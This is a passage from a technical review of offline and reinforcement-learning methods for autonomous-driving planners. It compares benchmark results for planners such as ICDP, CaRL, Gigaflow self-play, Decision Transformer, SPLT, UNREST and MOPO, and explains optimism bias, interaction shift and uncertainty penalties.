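ICDP has the highest average in five of the six settings and the lowest on the hard scenes with replayed traffic. Its one-standard-deviation range overlaps that of unconstrained offline learning everywhere except on the random scenes. The ranges come from snapshots only 2,000 updates apart, so they are a poor guide to how much a fresh training run would differ. The pattern is still encouraging because two of the largest gains are in reacting traffic, where compatibility with other road users should matter most. If the unconstrained version also lacked the ego penalty, as its name suggests, part of the gain may come from that penalty.

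The lead over earlier planners is weaker evidence for the interaction penalty, because cloning with the same network already beat Flow Planner, the best earlier planner in the comparison. In replayed traffic, cloning scored 78.4 on the hard scenes and 92.0 on the random ones, while Flow Planner scored 76.5 and 89.9.

On InterPlan, the benchmark of difficult interactions, ICDP scored 62.7 overall and Flow Planner scored 61.8. ICDP did better with jaywalking pedestrians (51.1 against 43.6) but much worse at steering around an obstacle (51.8 against 73.0), so it could have trouble with a van that blocks part of the lane. These scores are not comparable with those in *ExecDiffuser*, because Selim and colleagues list Diffusion Planner at 52.9 on InterPlan and *ExecDiffuser* lists it at 24.7.

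Selim and colleagues also ran ICDP on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed and interacted with other vehicles and drove alone through bends. The trials show that the planner can run with real sensors on a real vehicle. The researchers describe the evidence as qualitative and give no failure rates or comparison with another planner, so the trials do not show whether the interaction penalty made the truck safer.

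### Correlation is not a reaction

The logs in the merge example show that acceleration and waiting go together, but not why. Suppose half of the drivers behind are impatient and accelerate 90% of the time whatever the ego vehicle does, while the other half are patient and accelerate 10% of the time. Human drivers tell them apart by a cue that the log lacks, such as a flash of headlights, so they wait for the impatient ones and merge in front of the patient ones. As in the example, the log then shows the car behind accelerating in 90% of the cases where the human driver waited and 10% of the cases where the human driver merged. But a planner that always merges will meet an accelerating car half the time.

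Now suppose that all drivers are alike and that merging makes them less likely to accelerate. The log is identical, but a planner that always merges will meet an accelerating car only 10% of the time. The interaction shift is 2.2 in both cases, and no method can distinguish them from this log alone.

ICDP penalises merging in a recording where the car behind accelerated. This penalty is appropriate if drivers differ in patience, because that driver would probably have accelerated even if the planner's car had merged, but it is too strict if merging causes drivers to hold back. The value networks may instead overrate merging, because the logged merges were mostly in front of patient drivers.

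Selim and colleagues do not claim to predict how other road users will react, and they present not needing such predictions as an advantage of their method. Their score is a sound check on whether the data support a combination, but a low interaction shift is not evidence that the other driver will give way.

Better logs can reduce the problem. If an automated planner drove the recorded car, the developer can store every input that its decisions depended on. An unrecorded cue, such as another driver flashing their headlights, then cannot have influenced its decision to merge. Such logs help only if the planner sometimes acted differently in similar situations.

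### Training in traffic that reacts

In a simulator, the planner can merge and observe the reaction. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner by trial and error for 500 million steps on scenes from nuPlan. Its reward is mainly the share of the route covered at each step, and a collision ends the drive. Half of the training scenes replayed the recorded traffic. In the other half, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, drove the other vehicles. The results on Val14 were:

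| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned to the benchmark | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| Recorded human path, tracked by a controller | 93.5 | 80.3 |

ICDP and the standard version of CaRL both score 91.3 in replayed traffic, but ICDP scores 6.3 points lower in reacting traffic. The two papers' scores for Diffusion Planner differ by at most 0.3 points, so comparing results between them is reasonable. However, CaRL trained with the same driver model that the reacting-traffic test uses. The tuned version of CaRL trained for twice as long, with a reward that uses the same weights as the benchmark's score.

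The last row of the table illustrates interaction shift. The controller steers the ego vehicle along a path that a person drove safely, but the simulated cars around it do not move as the real ones did. The score falls by 13 points, mainly because of collisions.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CarPlanner*, also used reinforcement learning, but trained the planner in traffic that did not react to it. A network predicted other road users' motion once, at the start, and the prediction then stayed fixed. On Test14-Random, the planner scored 94.1 in replayed traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed at 90.1, but 91.1 in reacting traffic, slightly behind PDM-Closed at 91.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result in reacting traffic to the lack of reactions in training.

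CarPlanner lost only 3 points in reacting traffic, while ICDP lost 7 on the same set of scenes. CarPlanner probably lost less because a hand-written check helps it choose among its proposed trajectories by safety, progress and comfort. PLUTO, an imitation planner, lost 11 points in reacting traffic without such a check in Selim and colleagues' comparison, and lost 2 with one in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Adding such a check may therefore let a developer recover much of the loss without training the planner in reacting traffic.

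Reinforcement learning contributed less to CarPlanner's headline score than one might assume. The same design trained by imitation, with settings suited to imitation, reached 93.4 in replayed traffic. The reward also needed a term for staying close to the human driver's path. When it only penalized collisions and leaving the road, the planner mostly stood still and scored 31.8.

### Self-play

In self-play, every simulated road user learns at the same time as the planner. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in Gigaflow, a simulator that holds up to 150 road users in each scene. Training uses no human driving data. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

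One network controls every road user, but each has its own randomly chosen reward weights, vehicle size and goal. Some are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives as input the size, position and speed of nearby road users, but not their goals or reward weights. In the merge example, it would encounter both patient and impatient drivers, with no input identifying which were patient.

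The policy set new records on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo's recordings) without training on any of them. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on Val14 in reacting traffic, slightly above their own tuned planner. A policy can therefore score highly without practising with the benchmark's own driver model. On Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

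In a long simulated test, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every other driver was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, so this figure is not comparable to the US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference.

### Simulated drivers may not behave like people

A planner trained in simulation adapts to how the simulated traffic behaves. IDM responds to the vehicle ahead, so a simulated car brakes once the ego vehicle is in front of it and never speeds up to keep it out. A planner trained in such traffic may learn that it can force its way into a lane. In *nuPlan-R*, hand-written planners scored lower when the traffic reacted differently, which shows that a planner's score can depend on the driver model.

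Self-play can produce conventions that work only among copies of the same policy. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with a smaller network, placed two copies of their policy on a collision course in 63 scenes, one on a main road and the other behind a give-way line. None of the pairs collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the network changed who yielded in only one scene. A human driver on the main road would expect priority, so a policy that relies on the main-road car to yield could cause a crash.

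At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove past in front of them in 15%. The reward had no term for giving way, and the pedestrians in training followed fixed paths, so the policy could not learn how people react to a car that does not stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

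A small amount of human driving can correct some of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first clone a policy from as little as 30 minutes of recordings. They then train a second policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a penalty for differing from the clone in the situations it reaches:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{clone}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big]$$

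Here $o$ is what the policy observes, $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reward is simply +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed human traffic, the results were:

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
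| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with clone | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. In one example, the policy trained by self-play alone drove through narrow gaps, while the anchored policy waited for others to pass. But the anchored policy left the road more often, and the share of drives completed without a collision or leaving the road barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. Self-play alone might also have done better with a richer reward. Cornelisse and colleagues note that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural and cautious driving.

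The humans in this test repeated their recorded motion, so the test shows whether a planner fits in with what people did. Like the logs, it cannot show how they would have responded to the planner.

Researchers disagree about how closely to tie self-play to human data. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and rewards the policy for agreeing with a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses tie the policy to the logged behaviour and limit what it can discover. Some human data seems worthwhile for a cautious planner, since it must share the road with people who follow human conventions. The planner would still need protection against learning the bad habits in that data.

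Other recent work makes the simulations more realistic. Gigaflow moves pedestrians with the same equations as vehicles, whereas *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, goals and rewards and trains them together. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera-like images instead of lists of positions.

The Gigaflow and CaRL results come entirely from simulation, and both papers leave transfer to real cars for later work. Booher and colleagues report that their planner, also trained in simulation, ran on Nuro's real fleet. It estimates a task value and a risk for each trajectory that its cloned network proposes. If any trajectories have a risk below a set threshold, the planner chooses among them by task value. Otherwise, it switches to a recovery policy that minimises risk. Its choices stay close to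 human driving, but it cannot take an evasive action that the network did not propose.

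## Telling good decisions from good luck

A driving log records each merge once, with one outcome, whereas a planner in a simulator can repeat the same merge a thousand times and learn how often it fails. If the logged outcome was good, the driver may have chosen well, or the car behind may have happened to brake. Planners that treat driving as sequence prediction easily confuse good decisions with good luck, because they learn which actions came before good outcomes rather than how well each action turns out on average.

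### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) turns offline reinforcement learning into a prediction task. Each recorded drive becomes a sequence with three entries per step $t$: the return $\hat R_t$ (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the drive), the situation $s_t$ and the driver's action $a_t$. A transformer learns to predict $a_t$ from $s_t$, $\hat R_t$ and the last few steps, so training is behaviour cloning with the return as an extra input. Before a drive, the developer sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the car drives. If the target is 90 and the first reward is 8, the network picks its next action for a target of 82.

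The Trajectory Transformer searches for a high return instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) trains a transformer to predict the next situation and reward as well as the next action. The planner extends many possible sequences step by step and keeps those with the highest total of reward so far and predicted future return. The car takes the first action of the best sequence, and then the planner searches again.

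Both planners generate actions much like those in the logs, so Janner and colleagues see no need for explicit pessimism. This similarity makes the planners less likely to overrate actions that nobody tried, but they can still overrate actions that drivers tried and that happened to end well.

Villaflor and colleagues show the resulting optimism bias with a single choice between two actions, which the data contain equally often:

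| Action | Possible returns, equally likely | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +10 or −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Second | 6 or 4 | 5 | 4 |

The second action is better on average and in the worst case. The Trajectory Transformer correctly predicts all four outcomes, keeps the sequence with the highest return and so picks the first action. The Decision Transformer reproduces the share of each action among the recordings that earned the target return $R$:

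$$\pi(a\mid s,R)=\frac{P(R\mid s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(R\mid s,a')\,\pi_\beta(a'\mid s)}$$

$\pi_\beta$ is the policy of the recorded drivers. With the target set to 10, the highest return in the data, the numerator is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the first action and 0 for the second, so the planner always picks the first. It would do the same if the first action earned +10 only once in 100 tries and averaged −9.8. As long as only one action can produce the target, its chance of failure does not affect the choice.

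A lower target solves this example, since only the second action can return 6. But *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gamble in which even a modest target fails. One action always earns 1, while another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A planner asked for a return of 1 takes the gamble in a third of cases and averages −0.17, although it could earn 1 every time. More data would not help, because the formula gives this answer even with unlimited data.

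### When the target does not require luck

Asking for a high return can still work well when outcomes are nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return has a single best action, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The roundabout of Zhang and colleagues, with its tree-search data and flat speed reward, came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Almost any drive at normal speed without a collision earned close to the maximum return, so asking for a high return mostly meant asking not to crash. Even without the entropy weights, which do not separate luck from choice, their decision transformer crashed far less often than conservative Q-learning (49% of drives) or a cloned transformer (41%).

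*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces "counting on luck" to a mismatch between what the developer asks for and what the developer wants. When the two match, the method improves on the recorded policy, but perhaps only slightly if the action has little effect on success. Suppose that 90% of drivers keep their speed past the parked van and pass safely 99.9% of the time, while 10% brake and always pass safely. Asking for a safe pass raises the share of braking from 10% to 10.01%. The paper calls this failure over-conservatism, which here means staying close to the recorded drivers, most of whom did not slow down.

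### A lead car that may brake

Villaflor and colleagues tested the bias in a simple driving task. The ego vehicle follows another car in a straight line for ten seconds, with a top speed of 10 m/s. In half the trials, the lead car brakes hard at the last moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. In the other half, it speeds up and drives on. The ego vehicle can't tell in advance which will happen. It can brake at only 1 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop from full speed, so it has to leave room in case the lead car brakes.

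The reward is the distance travelled, minus 100 for a crash. About 100,000 steps of training data came from scripted drivers, some of whom followed too closely and crashed. The results average three training seeds with 100 trials each:

| Planner | Return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Best scripted driver in the data | 78.6 | 100% |
| SPLT, choosing by the worst predicted future | 78.5 | 100% |
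| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best driver's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| SPLT, choosing by the best predicted future | 46.6 | 69% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |

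With the highest target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. Hand-tuning the target removed the crashes, but the best setting differed by task. It was 86% of the highest recorded return in this braking task, 60% on one CARLA benchmark and 50% on another. Villaflor and colleagues found these values by running the model in the simulator, which a developer who has only logs cannot do.

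### Choosing the plan with the best worst case

SPLT (separated latent trajectory transformer), the remedy that Villaflor and colleagues propose, learns one model of how the ego vehicle might drive and another of how the world might respond. A short code selects a style of driving, such as following closely or hanging back. A second code selects a future, such as the lead car braking. Each consists of at most four binary digits and stays fixed over the planning horizon, so the planner can try all combinations, of which there are at most 256. For driving style $i$ and future $j$, the two models take turns predicting the next action and the next situation, and the planner adds up the predicted return $\hat R_{ij}$. It then chooses

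$$\max_i\,\min_j\,\hat R_{ij}$$

Take the neighbour who may cut in, with invented returns:

| Plan | Neighbour stays | Neighbour cuts in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Ease off | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Brake hard | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SPLT slows down, which is safe in both futures and loses little progress. If it chose by the best future, it would keep its speed. The version of SPLT that chose this way crashed in 31% of trials in the toy test, so most of the protection came from choosing by the worst case rather than from having two models.

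SPLT ignores how likely each future is when it chooses an action. If the +10 in the earlier example came up 95% of the time, the first action would average 9, but SPLT would still take the second, which averages 5. Suppose the world model adds a future in which the neighbour swerves across and stops, and easing off then returns −95. SPLT would brake hard, however rare that future is. With enough bad futures in the model, standing still may have the best worst case. Risk measures between the mean and the worst case can make the planner less cautious.

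SPLT's planning horizon is also short. In the CARLA tests, it simulated five steps, which is a second or less, and relied on a learned estimate of the return after that.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that the separation is incomplete. During training, the network that assigns the driving-style code sees the whole recorded sequence, including what the traffic did. A code could therefore come to represent accelerating while the lead car pulls away, even though the planner can't control the lead car. But SPLT tests each code against every predicted future, so choosing by the worst case may catch some of these errors.

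### SPLT on harder routes

Villaflor and colleagues also tested SPLT on two CARLA benchmarks. NoCrash asks the car to reach a destination in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town. The Leaderboard benchmark adds lane changes and motorway driving, and its driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and violations. Villaflor (2024), in *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving*, later reported new results, with a different set of Leaderboard routes:

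| Planner | NoCrash success, 2022 | NoCrash success, 2024 | Leaderboard score, 2022 | Leaderboard score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 99.7% | 68.5 | 52.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 95.3% | 97.7% | 51.7 | 46.4 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 92.0% | 93.0% | 63.4 | 41.8 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0% | 96.0% | 70.4 | 51.0 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 87.0% | 55.7 | 42.3 |
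| Implicit Q-learning | 99.0% | not reported | 66.5 | not reported |
| Scripted driver | 100% | 100% | 70.1 | 84.6 |

On NoCrash, the two optimistic planners did worse than plain cloning both times, which fits the explanation that they count on cooperation. SPLT did about as well as a Decision Transformer with a tuned target, without needing such tuning. In the 2022 results, SPLT was also almost level with the scripted driver that produced the Leaderboard data, but it was 32 points behind on the later routes.

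Implicit Q-learning beat SPLT on NoCrash in 2022 and came close to it on the Leaderboard, without a world model or worst-case planning. Its value estimate averages over the outcomes that followed an action, so one lucky outcome has little effect on the estimate. Averaging alone may therefore remove much of the optimism bias.

Villaflor found that many of SPLT's remaining failures involved vehicles approaching from the side or from behind in another lane. In one case the car changed lanes in front of a faster vehicle, which hit it. SPLT's input included only the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles in a few directions within a limited range, so such a vehicle was almost impossible to anticipate.

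The thesis also describes the "frozen robot problem", in which the only plan that looks safe is to do nothing. Villaflor's next planner, P2DBM, predicts each road user separately and lets them react to the ego vehicle at every step. It can predict that the car behind will slow down once the ego vehicle starts to merge, so merging no longer looks unsafe. In simulated merges, P2DBM outperformed the driver that produced its training data.

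### Averaging over luck before asking

Another remedy is to keep asking for a return but first remove the luck from it. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, sorts recorded sequences into groups and labels each sequence with its group's average return. In the two-action example, grouping by action gives labels of 0 and 5, and a planner asked for 5 picks the second action.

The grouping has to reflect what the driver did, not what happened to the driver. ESPER trains one network to assign groups that help to predict the recorded actions, while a second network tries to predict the next situation from the group and the history. If knowing the group helps to predict that the lead car will brake, the group reflects luck, so the first network also learns to make its groups useless for that prediction.

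In tests on games with random elements, where 1 is the best possible average, the results were:

| Method | Connect Four, random opponent | 2048 (a sliding-tile puzzle) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Yang and colleagues point out that two quite different behaviours can have the same average return. A planner asked for that return may blend them, for example by aiming between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the policy on a learned code $z$ that describes the future behaviour itself. The code must carry no information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and the latest action already give:

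$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid\tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid\tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0$$

MI stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. In use, the planner samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and follows the one with the highest estimate.

Both methods optimize for the highest average return, so they will select a policy that crashes on rare occasions if its other rewards outweigh the crashes. They also cannot correct for cues missing from the log, such as eye contact with a pedestrian.

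### UNREST: ignoring the return where chance decides it

Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (published at a conference in 2025), argue that such methods are hard to train on long, complicated drives. Instead of modeling the traffic, their planner, UNREST, looks for moments in a drive when chance had a large effect on the return and stops using the return at those moments.

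Two groups of networks predict the return from step $t$ onwards. One sees the drive up to the previous action, and the other also sees the new situation $s_t$. The uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

$$u_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(R_t\mid\tau_{<t},s_t)\,\|\,p(R_t\mid\tau_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose that the first group predicts a return of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A neighbouring car then cuts in, and the second group predicts 25 with a standard deviation of 5. If both predictions are normal distributions,

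$$u_t=\ln\frac{10}{5}+\frac{5^2+(50-25)^2}{2\times10^2}-\frac12\approx3.4$$

Li and colleagues mark a step as uncertain if it scores above 3, while most steps in their data score below 0.0001. An uncertain stretch starts at a marked step and ends once about two seconds pass without another marked step.

In the remaining, "certain" stretches, UNREST learns like a Decision Transformer, but the return it receives counts only the rewards up to the next uncertain stretch, and it also receives the number of steps that return covers. In uncertain stretches, a blank replaces the return, so the network learns to imitate the recorded driver. When driving, the planner finds the five most similar recorded situations and averages their uncertainty. If the average is low, it sets its target return to the 70th percentile of the returns it predicts for the next ten seconds, and if the average is high, it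 imitates the recorded drivers.

This design makes UNREST only as careful in uncertain stretches as the drivers in the logs. The shortened return can also leave out bad luck, not just good luck. Suppose a driver approaches the van fast, a child steps out, and the car hits her a second later. The return for the approach ends when the child appears, so it includes the fast progress but not the collision. UNREST also receives a coarse version of the return for the whole drive, but removing it changed the driving score by only about one point.

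The measure also reacts to surprises after they happen. While a child is hidden behind the van, $u_t$ stays low because nothing new reaches the network. The lookup can flag the place in advance only if similar recordings contained a surprise. If a child stepped out in just one of 1,000 recordings, the five nearest will seldom include that recording.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far UNREST's return can fall short of its target over $h$ steps:

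$$\delta\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)h^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability that a step has an unexpected outcome, $\alpha$ is the share of the data that achieves the target, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. With $h=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is informative only if fewer than one step in 1,200 has an unexpected outcome, so it is useful only for very predictable stretches of driving.

### UNREST in CARLA

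The training data were 30 hours of driving by CARLA's built-in scripted driver in four towns and four kinds of weather. Li and colleagues gave the other vehicles random speeds and fields of view, which the planner could not observe, to make them less predictable. They tested each planner with three seeds in one of the training towns and in a new town with new weather. The results in the new town, out of 100, were:

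| Planner | Driving score | Success | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 36.3 | 77.1 | 47.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 50.7 ± 2.8 | 42.8 | 78.7 | 57.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 52.2 ± 3.3 | 44.2 | 68.8 | 62.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 47.6 ± 1.2 | 46.4 | 81.8 | 47.3 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 54.8 ± 2.2 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 56.0 |
| ESPER | 51.2 ± 3.1 | 53.3 | 84.7 | 46.9 |
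| Dichotomy of Control | 54.4 ± 2.3 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 51.5 |
| SPLT | 56.4 ± 6.1 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 70.7 |
| UNREST | 62.9 ± 4.0 | 57.5 | 90.0 | 62.9 |
| Scripted driver (the expert) | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 68.6 | 95.8 | 77.5 |

A higher infraction score means fewer collisions and violations. SPLT scored highest of the learned planners, with 70.7 here and 73.9 in the training town. But it completed only 48.2% of the route here and 36.7% in the training town, because it often stood still. A stationary car commits few violations, so the infraction score alone would make SPLT look like the safest planner. Some of the standing still may come from poor settings, since Li and colleagues ran SPLT with the defaults. When Villaflor and colleagues tuned it for each benchmark, it completed over 90% of its Leaderboard routes.

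The driving score does not fully reflect this problem. On the Leaderboard, it is normally route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty, so it cannot exceed route completion. SPLT's score of 57.8 in the training town is well above its completion of 36.7, so Li and colleagues must have calculated the score differently.

UNREST has the best driving score and gets furthest along the route. Its infraction score is almost the same as that of implicit Q-learning, 62.9 against 62.6, and the scores are also close in the training town, at 70.2 and 68.4. UNREST therefore drives further than implicit Q-learning with a similar level of violations. It also drives further than the Decision Transformer, with far fewer violations.

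Much of that second improvement may not depend on measuring uncertainty. A variant that cut the returns every 100 steps, regardless of where the surprises were, scored 58.5 in the new town. It beat the Decision Transformer by 10.9 points, compared with 15.3 for UNREST. Returns over ten seconds depend less on luck than returns over a whole drive, and a developer can shorten them without extra networks.

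Another variant used a hand-written rule to decide when to imitate, based on cues such as the distance to a traffic light. Its infraction score in the new town was 72.5, the highest of any learned planner, but it completed only 43.8% of the route in the training town. Plain cloning completed 79.7% there, so imitation alone does not explain the low completion rate. One possible cause is the inertia problem, in which a cloned car stops and never restarts.

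UNREST is also fast enough for driving. It took about 2.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 9 for SPLT and 256 for the Trajectory Transformer, which is too slow to make ten decisions a second.

### World models that have seen only safe endings

Planning for the worst case requires a model that can predict a crash. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether models that generate video of the road ahead can do this. They gave two such models, Vista and GEM, dashcam footage from shortly before real collisions, and the models often generated a future without a collision. Almost all the dangerous situations in their training data had ended safely.

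The proposed remedy, the neutral world model, learns from both ordinary driving and real accident videos. Of its 15,639 training clips, 6,194 (40%) show a crash. Because another road user may fill only a small part of the image, the training loss gives extra weight to the areas that road users occupy. The model predicts collisions more faithfully than Vista and GEM, and it seldom generates one in routine driving. Training on so many crashes could easily make a model predict danger everywhere, which would keep a planner from ever moving.

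To choose an action, the model generates a future for each proposed trajectory, and a reward function scores that future for safety, progress and comfort. The researchers tested this on 200 difficult scenes in which two driving policies disagreed and only one succeeded. The neutral model picked the successful trajectory more reliably than Vista did. The neutral model also transferred without further training to recordings from a real van approaching a pedestrian dummy on a cart.

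The method as described generates one future per trajectory. If a trajectory has a 30% chance of ending in a collision and the model reproduces that chance accurately, the trajectory will still look safe 70% of the time. Generating ten independent futures per trajectory would reduce the chance of missing the collision to about 3%, but would take ten times as much computation.

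## Planning with several learned models that can disagree

A learned traffic model lets a planner test an action before taking it on the road. It predicts the next scene from the current scene and a proposed action, and repeating this step produces a simulated drive, or rollout. A rollout can include actions that no recorded driver took, but the model's predictions for them may be wrong, and a planner that searches for high returns tends to exploit such errors. Comparing predictions across an ensemble of traffic models can reveal some of these errors.

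### How a policy exploits a model's errors

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a traffic model on 45 minutes of camera recordings from a busy stretch of Interstate 80. The model predicts the next scene from the recent past, the ego vehicle's action and a latent variable, a random code that represents what other drivers might do. They then trained a policy inside the model to minimise a penalty for driving close to other cars or over lane markings.

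According to the model, this policy drove very well, with an average cost of 0.05. In the test it failed on every drive. A second policy had a higher predicted cost of 0.13 but succeeded in 73.5% of drives, because its training also penalised the model's uncertainty:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the driving cost of a predicted scene $\hat s$. To compute the uncertainty $U$, Henaff and colleagues run the model several times, each time switching off a different random set of the network's units (dropout), and add up the variances of the predictions. This imitates an ensemble without training several networks.

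| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100% |
| Policy with uncertainty penalty, best version | 74.8% |
| Policy with uncertainty penalty, model without latent variable | 69.1% |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.3% |
| Policy without uncertainty penalty | 0% |

Success meant reaching the end of the road segment without colliding or leaving the road. The test used log replay, in which other cars don't react, so some failures may have been collisions that real drivers in those cars would have prevented. Such collisions cannot explain the result in the last row, since even a car that never steered or braked did better.

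The latent code can make the model respond too weakly to the ego vehicle's actions. During training, a separate network that sees the next scene chooses the code, so the code can come to carry effects that those actions caused. Henaff and colleagues reduce this problem by sometimes replacing the code with a random one during training. The success rate rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, an increase about the size of the spread between training runs.

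### MOPO: a charge for uncertainty at every step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give a theoretical reason for such penalties. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the return that a policy would earn in the real world, and let $u(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the distance between the model's distribution of next situations and the true one. Then

$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

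where $\hat T$ is the learned model and $\lambda$ converts prediction error into lost return. A policy that scores well with the penalty must do at least that well in reality. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the right-hand side satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that a policy meets in the model. One $\lambda\epsilon_u$ is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model underrating the policy. The model should be accurate where the recorded drivers went, so the planner should do about as well as they did or better. It may also use actions that nobody took, as long as the model predicts their results reliably.

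The theoretical penalty is very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, returns range from −100 to 100. If a model's estimate of the chance of a crash is off by one percentage point, its estimate of the return can be off by about 2 points, twice the highest single-step reward. There is also no known way to compute a valid $u$ for a neural network. Yu and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ by hand and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

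This practical penalty also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues separate them by splitting the variance of a prediction:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\hat s\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(\hat s\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The first term measures how far models with different weights $\theta$ disagree on average. The second measures how much the outcome varies with the latent variable $z$ within each model. Suppose two models predict whether a neighbour will cut in, coded as 1 or 0:

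| | Both models predict 30% | One predicts 10%, the other 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a cut-in | 30% | 30% |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.04 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.46 | 0.50 |

MOPO's penalty is almost the same in both cases. It may usefully make a planner keep its distance from unpredictable traffic, but more data would never remove the penalty. A penalty on epistemic variance alone is zero when the models agree, so the driving cost must account for the 30% risk.

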